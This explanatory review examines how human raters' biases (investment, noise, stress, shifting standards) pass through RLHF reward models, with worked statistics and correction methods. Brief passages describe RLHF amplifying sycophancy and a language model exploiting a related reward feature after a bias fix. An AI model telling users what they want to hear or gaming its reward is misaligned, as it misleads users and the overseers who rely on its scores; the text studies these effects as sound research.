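The freelancers had to identify the source of a text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 specialists and 516 other readers which text was better. The specialists were writers from leading American master's (MFA) programmes in creative writing, and the other readers had college degrees.

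The MFA writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from identical instructions. Both groups of readers then saw pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without being told which was which. For some pairs they chose the better writing, and for others the passage closer to the original author's style.

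The researchers next fine-tuned GPT-4o, that is, trained it further, on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making a separate model for each. Readers compared the new passages with the human ones. The share of choices that went to the AI passage was:

| AI passage | Question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From instructions only | Closer in style | 29% | 51% |
| From instructions only | Better written | 27% | 57% |
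| After fine-tuning | Closer in style | 74% | 80% |
| After fine-tuning | Better written | 58% | 70% |

The first two rows come from converting the paper's odds ratios. For the MFA readers' judgements of style after fine-tuning, the paper reports an odds ratio of 8.16 and a predicted share of 74% for the AI passage, not the 89% that ordinary odds of 8.16 to 1 would give. The ratio divides the odds that readers pick the AI passage by the odds that they pick the human one. Since every win for one passage is a loss for the other, the two odds are reciprocals, and the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of about 2.85 to 1.

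Before fine-tuning, the two groups were 30 points apart on the quality of the writing, and only one preferred the AI. Afterwards they were 12 points apart and both preferred the AI. The change is large, though the comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the first stage used three models and 50 authors and the second used one model and 30 authors.

The MFA readers may have had a stake in the outcome because they had written the human passages. No reader judged her own work, but each judged work by people with similar training. A reader might have favoured the sort of prose that she and her classmates write, much as a labeller might favour answers that resemble her examples. Even so, the readers preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing.

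That isn't strong evidence against bias, because the MFA readers may no longer have recognised the AI's writing. Pangram, an automated detector, identified 97% of the AI passages before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. Before fine-tuning, the MFA readers liked passages less the more machine-like Pangram rated them. They may have rejected passages because they recognised them as AI-written, or they may have disliked faults that Pangram also picked up. Clichés accounted for only about 16% of this relationship. General readers showed no such dislike of detectable passages.

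The MFA readers also agreed with one another much more. On quality, their kappa was 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 afterwards, while the general readers' was 0.08 and then 0.12. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean that the specialists were better judges, because people who have attended similar workshops may share prejudices as well as skills, and general readers may disagree because they enjoy different kinds of books.

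### What would settle a disagreement

Suppose a chatbot's answer about painkillers is warm and clear but recommends a dangerous dose. A lay rater gives it a 5. A pharmacist gives it a 2 because she knows the dose is dangerous, and her score is the better one. A similar difference in knowledge may explain why members of targeted groups in the STAR project reported more hate speech than outsiders.

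If the dose is correct and the pharmacist just prefers shorter answers, the two raters want different things and neither has made a mistake. But if she gives the correct answer a 2 because she has spent a year working on a rival chatbot, her score is biased. The gap between her score and the lay rater's could be the same in all three cases.

A researcher could plant errors in half of a set of factual answers. A specialist who notices more errors should lower her scores mainly for the faulty half, while one who is just harsher would lower them for both halves. To test whether MFA readers object to AI authorship itself, a researcher could tell some of them that an AI wrote a passage and tell others that a person wrote it. Chakrabarty and colleagues hid the source from all readers, and they note that measuring the effect of revealing it needs a separate experiment.

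Telling raters the source of an answer would not isolate an investment effect, because a pharmacist might distrust all chatbots. To isolate it, a researcher would have to randomly assign some pharmacists to work on one chatbot first, then check whether they scored its wrong answers higher than the other pharmacists did.

Clark and colleagues recommend judging text by whether it is useful for a task instead of how human it seems. Researchers can also use usefulness to check raters. If a chef and a home cook disagree about two recipes, other people can cook both, and the researcher can see whose ratings better predicted which dish those people managed to make and enjoyed.

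Fiction has no objective test of quality, such as whether a dose is correct or a dinner turns out well. A researcher could show general readers the clichés a reader with an MFA had noticed and ask them to choose again. If they changed their minds, they may have missed something they cared about at first, or they may be deferring to an expert. If they kept their choice, the two groups probably value different things, and the developer would have to decide whom the model is for. Ouyang and colleagues raise the same question about text that mainly affects a minority group, and suggest giving more weight to labellers from that group.

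## What biased labels do to a reward model

A labeller's choices affect a language model only through the reward model, so the harm from a biased label depends on what the reward model learns from it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether labellers notice a label that doesn't match their own opinion. People rarely objected when they were shown an answer they had just rejected and told it was their choice.

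### Reasons for a choice they did not make

Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data from Anthropic. After half of the choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them for a reason. In four of the 20 comparisons, the page showed the response the person had rejected. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for people's failure to notice such a swap. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

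Wu's participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. After the swap, the page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Most of the reasons were less striking than that:

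| What the written reason referred to | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| The response shown on the page | 42 | 21% |
| The response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Only 42 of the reasons clearly defended a choice the person hadn't made. The people who described their real choice may have written from memory without rereading the page, or noticed the swap and not bothered to mention it. Nine people who hadn't objected to any of their swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

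The 91% figure suggests that asking labellers to explain their choices would catch few labels that a software fault or similar error had made wrong. Wu mentions one such fault in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and people had used the data for months before anyone found it. The 91% does not measure the share of labels that are wrong, because the swap came after the choice, and in ordinary labelling the developer records whichever response the labeller clicked.

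The experiment shows that some people will defend a choice because they believe it was theirs. It doesn't show that effort makes people favour a system, because all the participants did the same work and none judged the responses again. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people's later choices of faces matched the swapped choice, so defending an answer might make a labeller like it more. To test whether effort adds to this, a researcher could ask some people for a long defence and others for a single sentence, then have everyone judge the same pairs a week later.

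### Randomly reversed labels

Wu also deliberately corrupted labels to measure the effect on reward models. He reversed a random share of the labels on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, from none to half, and trained two small reward models on the results, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion. He then tested them on 8,552 pairs whose labels he had not changed.

His two main measures were pairwise accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the response people preferred the higher score, and the margin, which is the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The margin halved when he reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. But the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. With half of the labels reversed, it fell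 by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing.

The arithmetic of random reversals explains most of this. If people prefer A to B with probability p, and a share s of the labels are reversed at random, the recorded preference for A is:

recorded preference = 0.5 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5)

Suppose that 80% of people prefer A. If 30% of the labels are reversed at random, A wins 62% of the recorded comparisons, and the preference for A falls from 1.39 to 0.49 in log-odds. Random reversals weaken every preference, but they don't change which response is preferred while s, the share of labels reversed, is below 0.5. At 0.5, the preferences disappear. Below that point, accuracy changes little because it depends only on which response scores higher.

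A developer could undo a uniform halving of the margins by doubling all the scores. The greater harm comes when the signal becomes too weak for the reward model to rank responses correctly. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model changed its preference on about 11% of the test pairs. Its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so it must have gone from right to wrong on about 6% of pairs and from wrong to right on about 5%. A preference counts as right here if it matches the original label, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own labellers only about 63% of the time.

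As the labels got worse, the smaller model also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

To test whether this would affect the responses users get, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest, and the reward model trained on the original labels then scored all the picks. The score rose by 0.335 when that model made the picks, but picks by the model trained with half the labels reversed were no better than random. No person judged the picks, and the model trained on the original labels was scoring its own, so the 0.335 gain is probably an overestimate.

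The scores that the damaged reward models gave their chosen responses kept rising as they had more to choose from. This would happen with any scoring rule, even a random one, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight. But a developer who watched only those scores would think the selection was working.

In a last variation, Wu reversed 30% of the labels, concentrating the reversals on either the closest pairs or the clearest ones. Reversing the closest pairs nearly eliminated the margin and changed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, compared with 23% for the clearest. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns. The result is surprising and needs repeating, because one would expect a reversed label on an obvious pair to be more misleading. If it holds, it is a problem for projects whose labellers have an investment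 effect, since that effect changes choices mainly when two responses are close in quality.

### Why a shared bias does not average out

Unlike random reversals, an investment effect pushes all the labels in the same direction, so averaging more of them doesn't remove it. Suppose 100 people rate an output, and each score contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. These errors partly cancel, so the typical error in the average is 1/√100, or 0.1 points. If all 100 people have also worked on the system and give it an extra 0.3 points, the average rises by the full 0.3 points.

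| Raters | Typical error from noise | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The last column is the square root of 0.3² + 1/n, where n is the number of raters. With 100 raters, a developer would report the average with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.2, but the interval would miss the true quality about 85% of the time.

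Raters' errors can also be correlated without all pointing the same way, for instance if one team had a strict trainer and another a lenient one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people on the same team. Survey statisticians divide the number of raters by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, so these 1,000 people provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. The typical error from noise would be 0.14 instead of 0.03, but the 0.3 error from a shared bias would stay the same. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

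### Opinions formed on the spot

Some ratings of harm show the difference between individual and shared errors. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, then looked for pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. Two of the pairs had these ratings:

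| Subject of both requests | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

About the same share of raters changed their scores sharply in each pair. For the app, some scores rose and others fell, so the averages hardly moved. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, and recruiting more raters wouldn't have removed the difference. The two reactor requests may not be fully equivalent, since the first was about ignoring alarms and the second was about maximising power output, which sounds less like sabotage. Even so, a developer who had used only one wording would not have known how much the score depended on it.

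Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't record an opinion the rater already held. Some raters have no real opinion but answer because the task requires it, while others form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In PRISM, a public dataset, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given identical text scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of them and had formed one on the spot in 14. They selected only cases with gaps this large, so the counts don't show how common such ratings are.

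If labellers form opinions on the spot, their recent work could influence what comes to mind. Someone who spent the morning correcting invented dates may be thinking about accuracy, while someone who spent it rewriting stiff replies may be thinking about tone. That afternoon, they might prefer different answers from the same pair, even though neither has grown fonder of the system or needs to justify their effort. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test this.

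### Removing inconsistent raters

An obvious response is to drop raters who contradict themselves, as Ghafouri and colleagues tried with the PluriHarms ratings. For each rater, they compared the variation in scores for requests on one theme, such as self-harm, with the variation in a random selection of that rater's scores. They counted raters as consistent if their scores varied little within a theme.

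The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent raters therefore changes the standard of judgment as well as reducing noise. The researchers report that this kind of filtering reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

Their appendix suggests a lower figure. They simulated panels of five raters and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent raters gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. Adding the two counts gives 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to combine the effect of removing inconsistent raters with the effect of removing consistent ones. If so, the relevant figure for a developer who wants to filter out inconsistent raters is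 11.3%.

Even 11.3% is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests, on which a small change in the panel can reverse the verdict. Using a random half of the raters might also have changed some verdicts, but the simulation did not include that comparison.

The measure may also penalise careful raters. Suppose one rater gives a harm score of 90 to every request that mentions self-harm, including one from somebody who wants to know which household objects to lock away. Another gives that request 20 and a request for methods 95. The first rater looks more consistent, but the second has paid more attention to what each person wanted. A developer who removed the second rater would keep those who react to the topic. This might explain why consistent raters gave higher harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better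 reward model.

### From labels to the trained model

A small bias that raters share can become a large one by the end of training. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, when raters prefer one response 53% of the time instead of 50%, the reward gap grows by about 0.12. Two equally good responses could end up with this gap if a fifth of the labels came from raters whose history made them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the first.

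The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of producing the first response rather than the second by:

e^(score gap / strength of the penalty)

The effect depends heavily on the penalty. The strengths below are illustrative, and the last column assumes that the language model originally produced the two responses equally often:

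| Strength of the penalty | Odds multiplied by | Share of the favoured response after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

The trained model reproduces the raters' slight preference when the penalty is 1, and follows it more consistently than they did when the penalty is weaker. Real training never reaches this ideal result, and how close it comes varies.

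Training amplifies real differences in quality in the same way. If the second response were better by 1 in log-odds, the reward model would still score it 0.88 higher, and training would favour it. The bias changes which response training favours only if the real difference in quality is less than 0.12.

Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia analyse the same mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They conclude that training can amplify a bias in the reward but doesn't create it, so the bias must come from the feedback. They assume unlimited data and a reward model that can fit it perfectly, which means the bias would survive even if the developer collected more labels and used a larger reward model.

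Their analysis also complicates the arithmetic above. If training changes the language model only slightly, a type of response becomes more common when its average reward is higher. If training changes the model a lot, rare responses with very high scores matter more and can reverse this effect. Suppose that biased labels give numbered lists a slightly higher average score, but the few highest-scoring responses are written in paragraphs. Lists would become more common after a little training but could become less common after a lot.

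### Pairs from one system and pairs from two

A reward model normally sees only the text of a response, not the name of the system that wrote it. If labellers' investment in their own system shifts their ratings of all its responses equally, the shift cancels when both responses in a pair come from that system. This bias would therefore have done little harm in InstructGPT's training data, which mostly compared outputs of OpenAI's imitation models.

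If the pairs mix her system's responses with a rival's, the reward model can't learn that she favours a particular system, but it can learn to give higher scores to whatever makes that system's writing different. Suppose her system uses numbered steps in 80% of its answers, the rival uses them in 20%, and the answers are equally good. If her investment effect is 0.3 in log-odds, she picks her own system's answer about 57% of the time.

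When only one answer in a pair uses numbered steps, that answer comes from her system 94% of the time, so answers with steps win about 56.6% of these pairs. A reward model that could detect only the format would give numbered steps a bonus of about 0.26, turning nearly all of her favour for the system into a reward for that format.

The developer may then use this reward model to train a single system. The bonus for steps doesn't cancel out in that training, because some of the system's answers use steps and others don't. A real reward model can detect many features, so it would probably spread the bonus over several of the system's habits, such as its usual opening line or answer length. If correcting errors had made her think worse of the system, as it seems to have done in the first face-finding experiment, the reward model would penalise those habits instead.

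Testing the reward model on more of her choices would not reveal the bias, because the bias makes the model look more accurate on them. When two systems are equally good, a reward model that always prefers hers agrees with her 57% of the time and with a newcomer 50% of the time.

Accuracy can also mislead a developer who knows about the bias and tries to remove it. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes how fixing a reward model's bias towards one feature can push the language model trained with it towards a related feature. For instance, if a developer removes the bonus for numbered steps, the language model might instead exploit a bonus for the system's usual opening line. The paper proves that accuracy on a fixed set of test responses can't distinguish this outcome from a successful repair, even if the testers know the true quality of every response.

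### Stress as another source of bias

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters who work for long periods under stress come to prefer responses that comfort the user immediately and unconditionally and put off practical advice. They reason that if many raters work under the same conditions, they might all shift in this direction, and a model trained on their labels would become more comforting too.

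The hypothesized bias applies to a type of answer rather than a particular system, so it would affect labels even if one system produced every pair of answers. It could also occur in raters who have put no work into the system they are judging.

The researchers make five predictions:

| Prediction | What a test would need |
|---|---|
| Raters' preference for comforting responses grows as they see more distressing material | Developers' private records of individual raters |
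| Models are most comforting on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on factual questions | Outputs from any model |
| Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on distressing prompts | Models with known differences in raters or working conditions |
| On distressing prompts, affected models offer more comfort relative to practical help | The same |
| On prompts that might call for a refusal, affected models offer support instead of a standard warning | The same |

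Nobody has tested the hypothesis yet. Only the first prediction is about raters, and the others could come true for different reasons. One alternative explanation the researchers list is that a company might deliberately train its model to be warm. They have planned a pilot study that would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model, on 200 prompts to check whether their measures of comforting language are reliable. The pilot couldn't test whether stress affects raters, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the comparisons generated for that model's training.

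The evidence that annotation work is stressful comes mainly from people who moderate content or label it for safety, with much less from people who rank chatbot answers. Li and colleagues found a small clue in the PluriHarms ratings that exposure to unpleasant material could matter, as people who reported more experience of online toxicity rated requests as more harmful. But the raters' traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, and people who have experienced a lot of abuse online may differ from others in many other ways.

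Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters under neutral conditions with raters under induced stress, which would need ethical review. The experiment could also separate the effects of stress from those of effort. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either distressing conversations or equally tedious neutral ones for an hour, then have everyone choose between the same stored answers. If only the people who read distressing conversations came to prefer comforting answers, distress would be a more likely cause than the effort of reading.

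## Detecting and correcting the bias

A developer that wants to find out whether its raters have an investment effect has to control what work they did beforehand. It could randomly assign some raters to spend two weeks correcting a chatbot and give the others no such work. All the raters would then score the same stored answers from that chatbot and a rival, in mixed order and with the chatbots' names hidden. None of the AI experiments described so far did all of this. The face-finding experiments came close, but each participant rated only one system.

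### The difference between two differences

Suppose the average scores on a seven-point scale are:

| | Chatbot some raters worked on | Rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who did the work | 5.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Raters who did not | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.2 |

Raters with no history with the chatbot rated it 0.2 points above its rival, while those who had worked on it rated it 0.6 points above. The investment effect is the difference, 0.4 points. Comparing only the chatbot's scores (5.6 from those who had worked on it and 5.1 from those who hadn't) would give 0.5. That includes 0.1 points of ordinary leniency, since the raters who had worked on the chatbot also scored the rival 0.1 points higher.

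The subtraction doesn't rule out the possibility that raters learned something, so the developer could plant errors in some of the stored answers. Raters who learned something should mark those answers down more than newcomers do, while raters who only grew fond of the chatbot should rate them generously too. A third group could read the chatbot's answers for two weeks without correcting any, to separate the effect of work from that of familiarity.

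In another version, half of the raters work on one chatbot and half on the other. If the effect is the same for both chatbots, one group would rate the first chatbot 0.6 points above the second, and the other group would rate it 0.2 points below. The gap of 0.8 is twice the investment effect. Because both groups have worked equally hard, tiredness and practice at rating should affect them alike. However, the same gap would appear if work on one chatbot had an effect of 0.8 and work on the other had none, so a group that did no work is still useful to tell these cases apart.

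### How many raters it takes

Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists. For a simple comparison of two equal groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about 15.7 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.4 takes about 100 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 390. Detecting an effect of 0.29, Pelled's average for digital products that people did not customise, would take about 190.

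Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, suggests an effect size of 0.4 as a first estimate of the smallest effect that interests psychologists. He warns that experiments comparing groups or testing interactions need 100, 200 or more participants, and that researchers commonly use too few.

For the design above, the relevant standard deviation is that of the gap between each rater's scores for the two chatbots. Scoring more answers makes this gap less noisy. Suppose raters' tastes make the gap vary by 0.6 points from rater to rater, and chance adds 1.5 points of variation to any single pair of answers. Detecting an effect of 0.4 points would take about 260 raters per group if each scored one pair, or about 50 if each scored 20 pairs. Even with unlimited pairs it would take about 35, because tastes would still differ.

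### Raters who leave

Random assignment protects the comparison only if the groups stay intact. Suppose working on the chatbot doesn't change how raters score it. Of 100 raters who start work on it, 70 would score it 0.5 points above the rival and 30 would score it 0.5 points below. Their average gap is 0.2 points, the same as in the group that did no work on it. If the 30 who dislike the chatbot quit in the second week, the average gap among those left is 0.5, and the developer would wrongly conclude that investment raised the gap by 0.3 points.

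Recruiting 30 replacements would restore the sample size but not remove the bias, since replacements who dislike the chatbot would tend to quit too. It is better to pay people who leave to complete the final ratings, and to analyse them with their original group. If that isn't possible, the developer can count the dropouts and calculate what scores from them would erase the result. In the worked example, if 10 of 100 invested raters had left, they would have to rate the chatbot an average of 3.4 points below its rival to bring the group's average gap down to 0.2. If 30 had left, a deficit of about 0.7 points would be enough, which is plausible for people who quit.

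### Hiding the source

*Beyond Belief* (2026), a paper on how misinformation affects language models, describes a practical way to blind raters. The annotators graded replies for harm from sheets with shuffled rows and no labels for the experimental condition, and no annotator saw another's sheet. A third annotator received 20 replies, including ten on which the first annotator had disagreed with an automated grader. The other ten, on which the first two annotators had agreed, were hidden among them to check whether the third applied a similar standard.

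Removing a label doesn't help if two weeks of corrections have taught raters to recognise a chatbot's writing. To check, the developer can ask all the raters at the end to guess which chatbot wrote each answer. If invested raters guess correctly 70% of the time and the others 50%, the blinding has failed for the people whose bias the experiment is meant to measure.

### Anchor items

A developer that can't run an experiment can still check whether its raters' standards have changed by hiding some answers they rated earlier, called anchor items, among the new ones. Suppose a team gave a chatbot's answers an average of 4.2 in January and gives a new version's answers 4.9 in June, a rise of 0.7 points. The anchor items averaged 4.1 in January and 4.4 in June. If the team has become 0.3 points more lenient, the new version is better by the remaining 0.4.

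This correction assumes the shift is the same for every output. If raters have become more lenient about tone but not about facts, scores will rise for anchors with a brusque tone but not for those with factual errors. The average shift will then be wrong for a new version whose mix of faults differs from that of the anchors. Comparing the shift across several kinds of anchor can help detect this.

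Using anchor items also assumes that raters don't remember their earlier scores, whereas the retrospective pretest relies on memory. A rater who recalls giving an answer a 4 may give it another 4 to be consistent. If that happened for half of the anchor scores in the example, the average anchor score would rise by only 0.15 points, and the developer would credit the new version with an improvement of 0.55.

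*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* cites research suggesting that a rating can also depend on what the rater judged beforehand. A January answer may look worse in June because it follows several better ones, which would hide some of the team's new leniency.

A few anchors give only a rough estimate of the shift. If the change in an anchor's score has a standard deviation of 1 point, 30 anchors scored once each would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.36, so a rise of 0.3 could be due to chance. With 200 anchors, the interval would be about ±0.14.

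A developer can't separate leniency from an investment effect using anchors from only one system. If the team worked on chatbot A all spring, the developer also needs old answers from a rival. A rise of 0.5 points for A's anchors and 0.1 for the rival's would mean that the team now favours A by 0.4 points more than before. Without a comparison group, the developer couldn't be sure that the team's work on A caused the change.

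### The many-facet Rasch model

Differences in severity do little harm when every rater scores everything. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people scored teams' creative proposals, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Because all four scored every proposal, correcting for severity left the comparison between teams unchanged. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, counts differences in severity as disagreement, so it was close to zero even though the raters ranked the proposals fairly similarly.

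Large labelling projects rarely have every rater score every output, so some outputs go to harsher raters than others. The many-facet Rasch model, which Sachdeva and Boudol applied to hate speech, corrects for this. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by Thomas Eckes for people who run language examinations, defines a facet as any part of the measurement situation assumed to affect scores systematically. For AI ratings, the basic version is:

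log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = output quality − rater severity − threshold for step k

Each score has its own threshold because moving from 6 to 7 may be harder than moving from 3 to 4. If raters judge several qualities, such as accuracy and coherence, the model also subtracts a term for how hard it is to score well on each.

If an answer has a quality of 1.5 and the threshold between scores of 4 and 5 is 0.2, a rater with a severity of 0.5 has log-odds of 0.8 of giving a 5 rather than a 4, or odds of 2.2 to 1. For a rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds are 1.8, or odds of 6 to 1. Software estimates quality, severity and the thresholds together, and it uses outputs that several people scored to place the raters on a common scale.

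A developer looking for an investment effect adds a term for each combination of rater group and system:

log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = output quality − rater severity − threshold for step k + group's favour for the system

A favour of 0.4 would multiply the odds of the higher score by about 1.5. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003), a tutorial on the method, covers this kind of uneven severity as one of five rater effects.

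Khamboonruang (2023), in *Detecting differential rater severity in a high-stakes EFL classroom writing assessment*, found a close parallel among teachers of English as a foreign language, who scored their own students' writing less severely than the statistical model predicted and one another's students more severely. The effort teachers had invested in their students may explain this, but so may their familiarity with them, and nobody had assigned the students to teachers to test for bias.

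Such an analysis usually measures leniency and severity relative to a teacher's own average, so a teacher who is lenient with some students must be severe with others, and these are not two separate biases. The same applies to the chatbot scores above. If each group had only a general leniency and each chatbot only a general quality, the invested raters would have given 5.5 and 5.1. They gave 5.6 and 5.0, so they appear to favour their own chatbot by 0.1 and penalise the rival by 0.1. The other group shows the reverse pattern. The investment effect of 0.4 is the sum of the sizes of all four departures, so a developer who treated the first 0.1 as the whole effect would understate it by a factor of four.

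### Applications to language models

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries from a dataset OpenAI released. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models, on seven-point scales. T5, which was trained on example summaries, had the highest average score of the language models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people.

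Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some sources had looked good only because lenient raters scored them. That is hard to reconcile with how the ratings were collected. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so each source should have had much the same raters, and differences in their severity should have largely cancelled out. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each source, and the resulting quality estimates are comparable only if the models' zero points match. The new ranking may be partly due to that choice. The researchers describe their work as a proof of concept.

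Some raters' estimated severity varied from source to source, as it would if they favoured particular systems. But many of these estimates came from small samples and may be noise. A single model with a term for the source might have tested this, but it couldn't be estimated from the data.

In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues analysed safety ratings from DICES, a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. They randomly chose five of the 123 raters and used their answers to six questions about each of 100 conversations. The most and least severe raters differed by 2.49 in log-odds, so the least severe rater's odds of choosing the category indicating more harm were about 12 times the most severe rater's. Yet each rater applied their own standard consistently. The analysis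 also suggested that the six questions measured several things, which weakens the case for a model that gives each conversation a single level of harm.

Sachdeva and Boudol's work on hate speech shows how to compare a new group of raters with an established one. They fixed the hatefulness of each comment at the value estimated from human ratings, then placed nine language models on that scale as raters. They also tested whether each model's severity changed with the group a comment targeted. It changed significantly in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group, and all nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than expected. A developer could use the same method to estimate the quality of some outputs from newcomers' scores, hold those estimates fixed, and measure how far invested raters depart from them for each system.

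*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one model to human ratings of summaries and another to ratings by language models. A researcher can use separate models to check whether the two groups rank the summaries differently, but would also need a way to link the two scales to compare how harshly the groups rate.

Automated raters don't have to justify their effort, but their standards can still change when a company updates them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits language models using more than 100,000 scores of student essays, and tests for changes in severity between versions of a model. Each judge scored every essay more than once, which would be impractical with human raters at that scale.

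### When every rater has worked on the system

The model can detect favour only if some raters don't share it. Suppose that everyone who scored a chatbot had also worked on it, and that their average score was 5.6. In points rather than log-odds, all of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Quality | Investment effect | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raters are fair | 5.6 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Work has made them fonder of the chatbot | 5.2 | +0.4 | 5.6 |
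| Work has made them tired of it | 5.9 | −0.3 | 5.6 |

More scores from the same people wouldn't show which explanation is right. High agreement wouldn't either, since raters can share a bias, as Niu and colleagues point out.

The problem is just as bad if invested raters score only their own chatbot and newcomers score only the rival. The two sets of scores then have no raters or answers in common, so a difference in quality can't be told apart from a difference in rater severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend about three to five ratings per output, but warn that repeated ratings aren't enough unless raters and items also overlap. Even with five invested raters per answer, the scores would fit the explanations in the table equally well.

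The missing information has to come from outside the original ratings. Held-out labellers could score some of the same answers, or the developer could include answers whose quality it can check, such as computer programs that pass or fail their tests.

### Giving doubtful labels less weight

When the ratings are pairwise choices for training a reward model, a developer can keep every label but let the suspicious ones count for less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested a way to do this. Their version of the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies the difference in reward by a number, β, which represents how reliably people choose the response with the higher reward. Developers usually use the same β for every label. Horter and colleagues instead have a language model estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced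 the choice, and set β for that label to:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how steeply it falls. With the settings for their larger dataset (k = 30 and θ = 0.4), the results are:

| Estimated probability of bias (D) | β |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |

A label with β near zero has almost no influence on the reward model. The detector's output depends on both the question and the response the person chose, so a label keeps full weight when the person avoids a common error on a misleading question.

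The researchers used two datasets of questions designed to provoke errors such as anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information. One had 205 questions and the other about 29,000. Each question came with an unbiased answer and a biased one. The researchers simulated biased labellers instead of using people, marking the biased answer as better in three of every four labels. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train a language model.

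On the larger dataset, the language model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training, 1.8% after training with β fixed at 1, and 67.6% after training with the variable β. On the smaller dataset, it chose the unbiased answer 49.2% of the time after training with the variable β, compared with about 10% for fixed values. The 49.2% rate was 8.3 percentage points higher than before training, but with only 21 test questions, the improvement was not significant.

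Lower fixed values of β didn't help. The chance of each choice depends only on β multiplied by the difference in reward, so the reward model can make up for a halved β by doubling its rewards. Variable weights work because they change how much labels count relative to one another.

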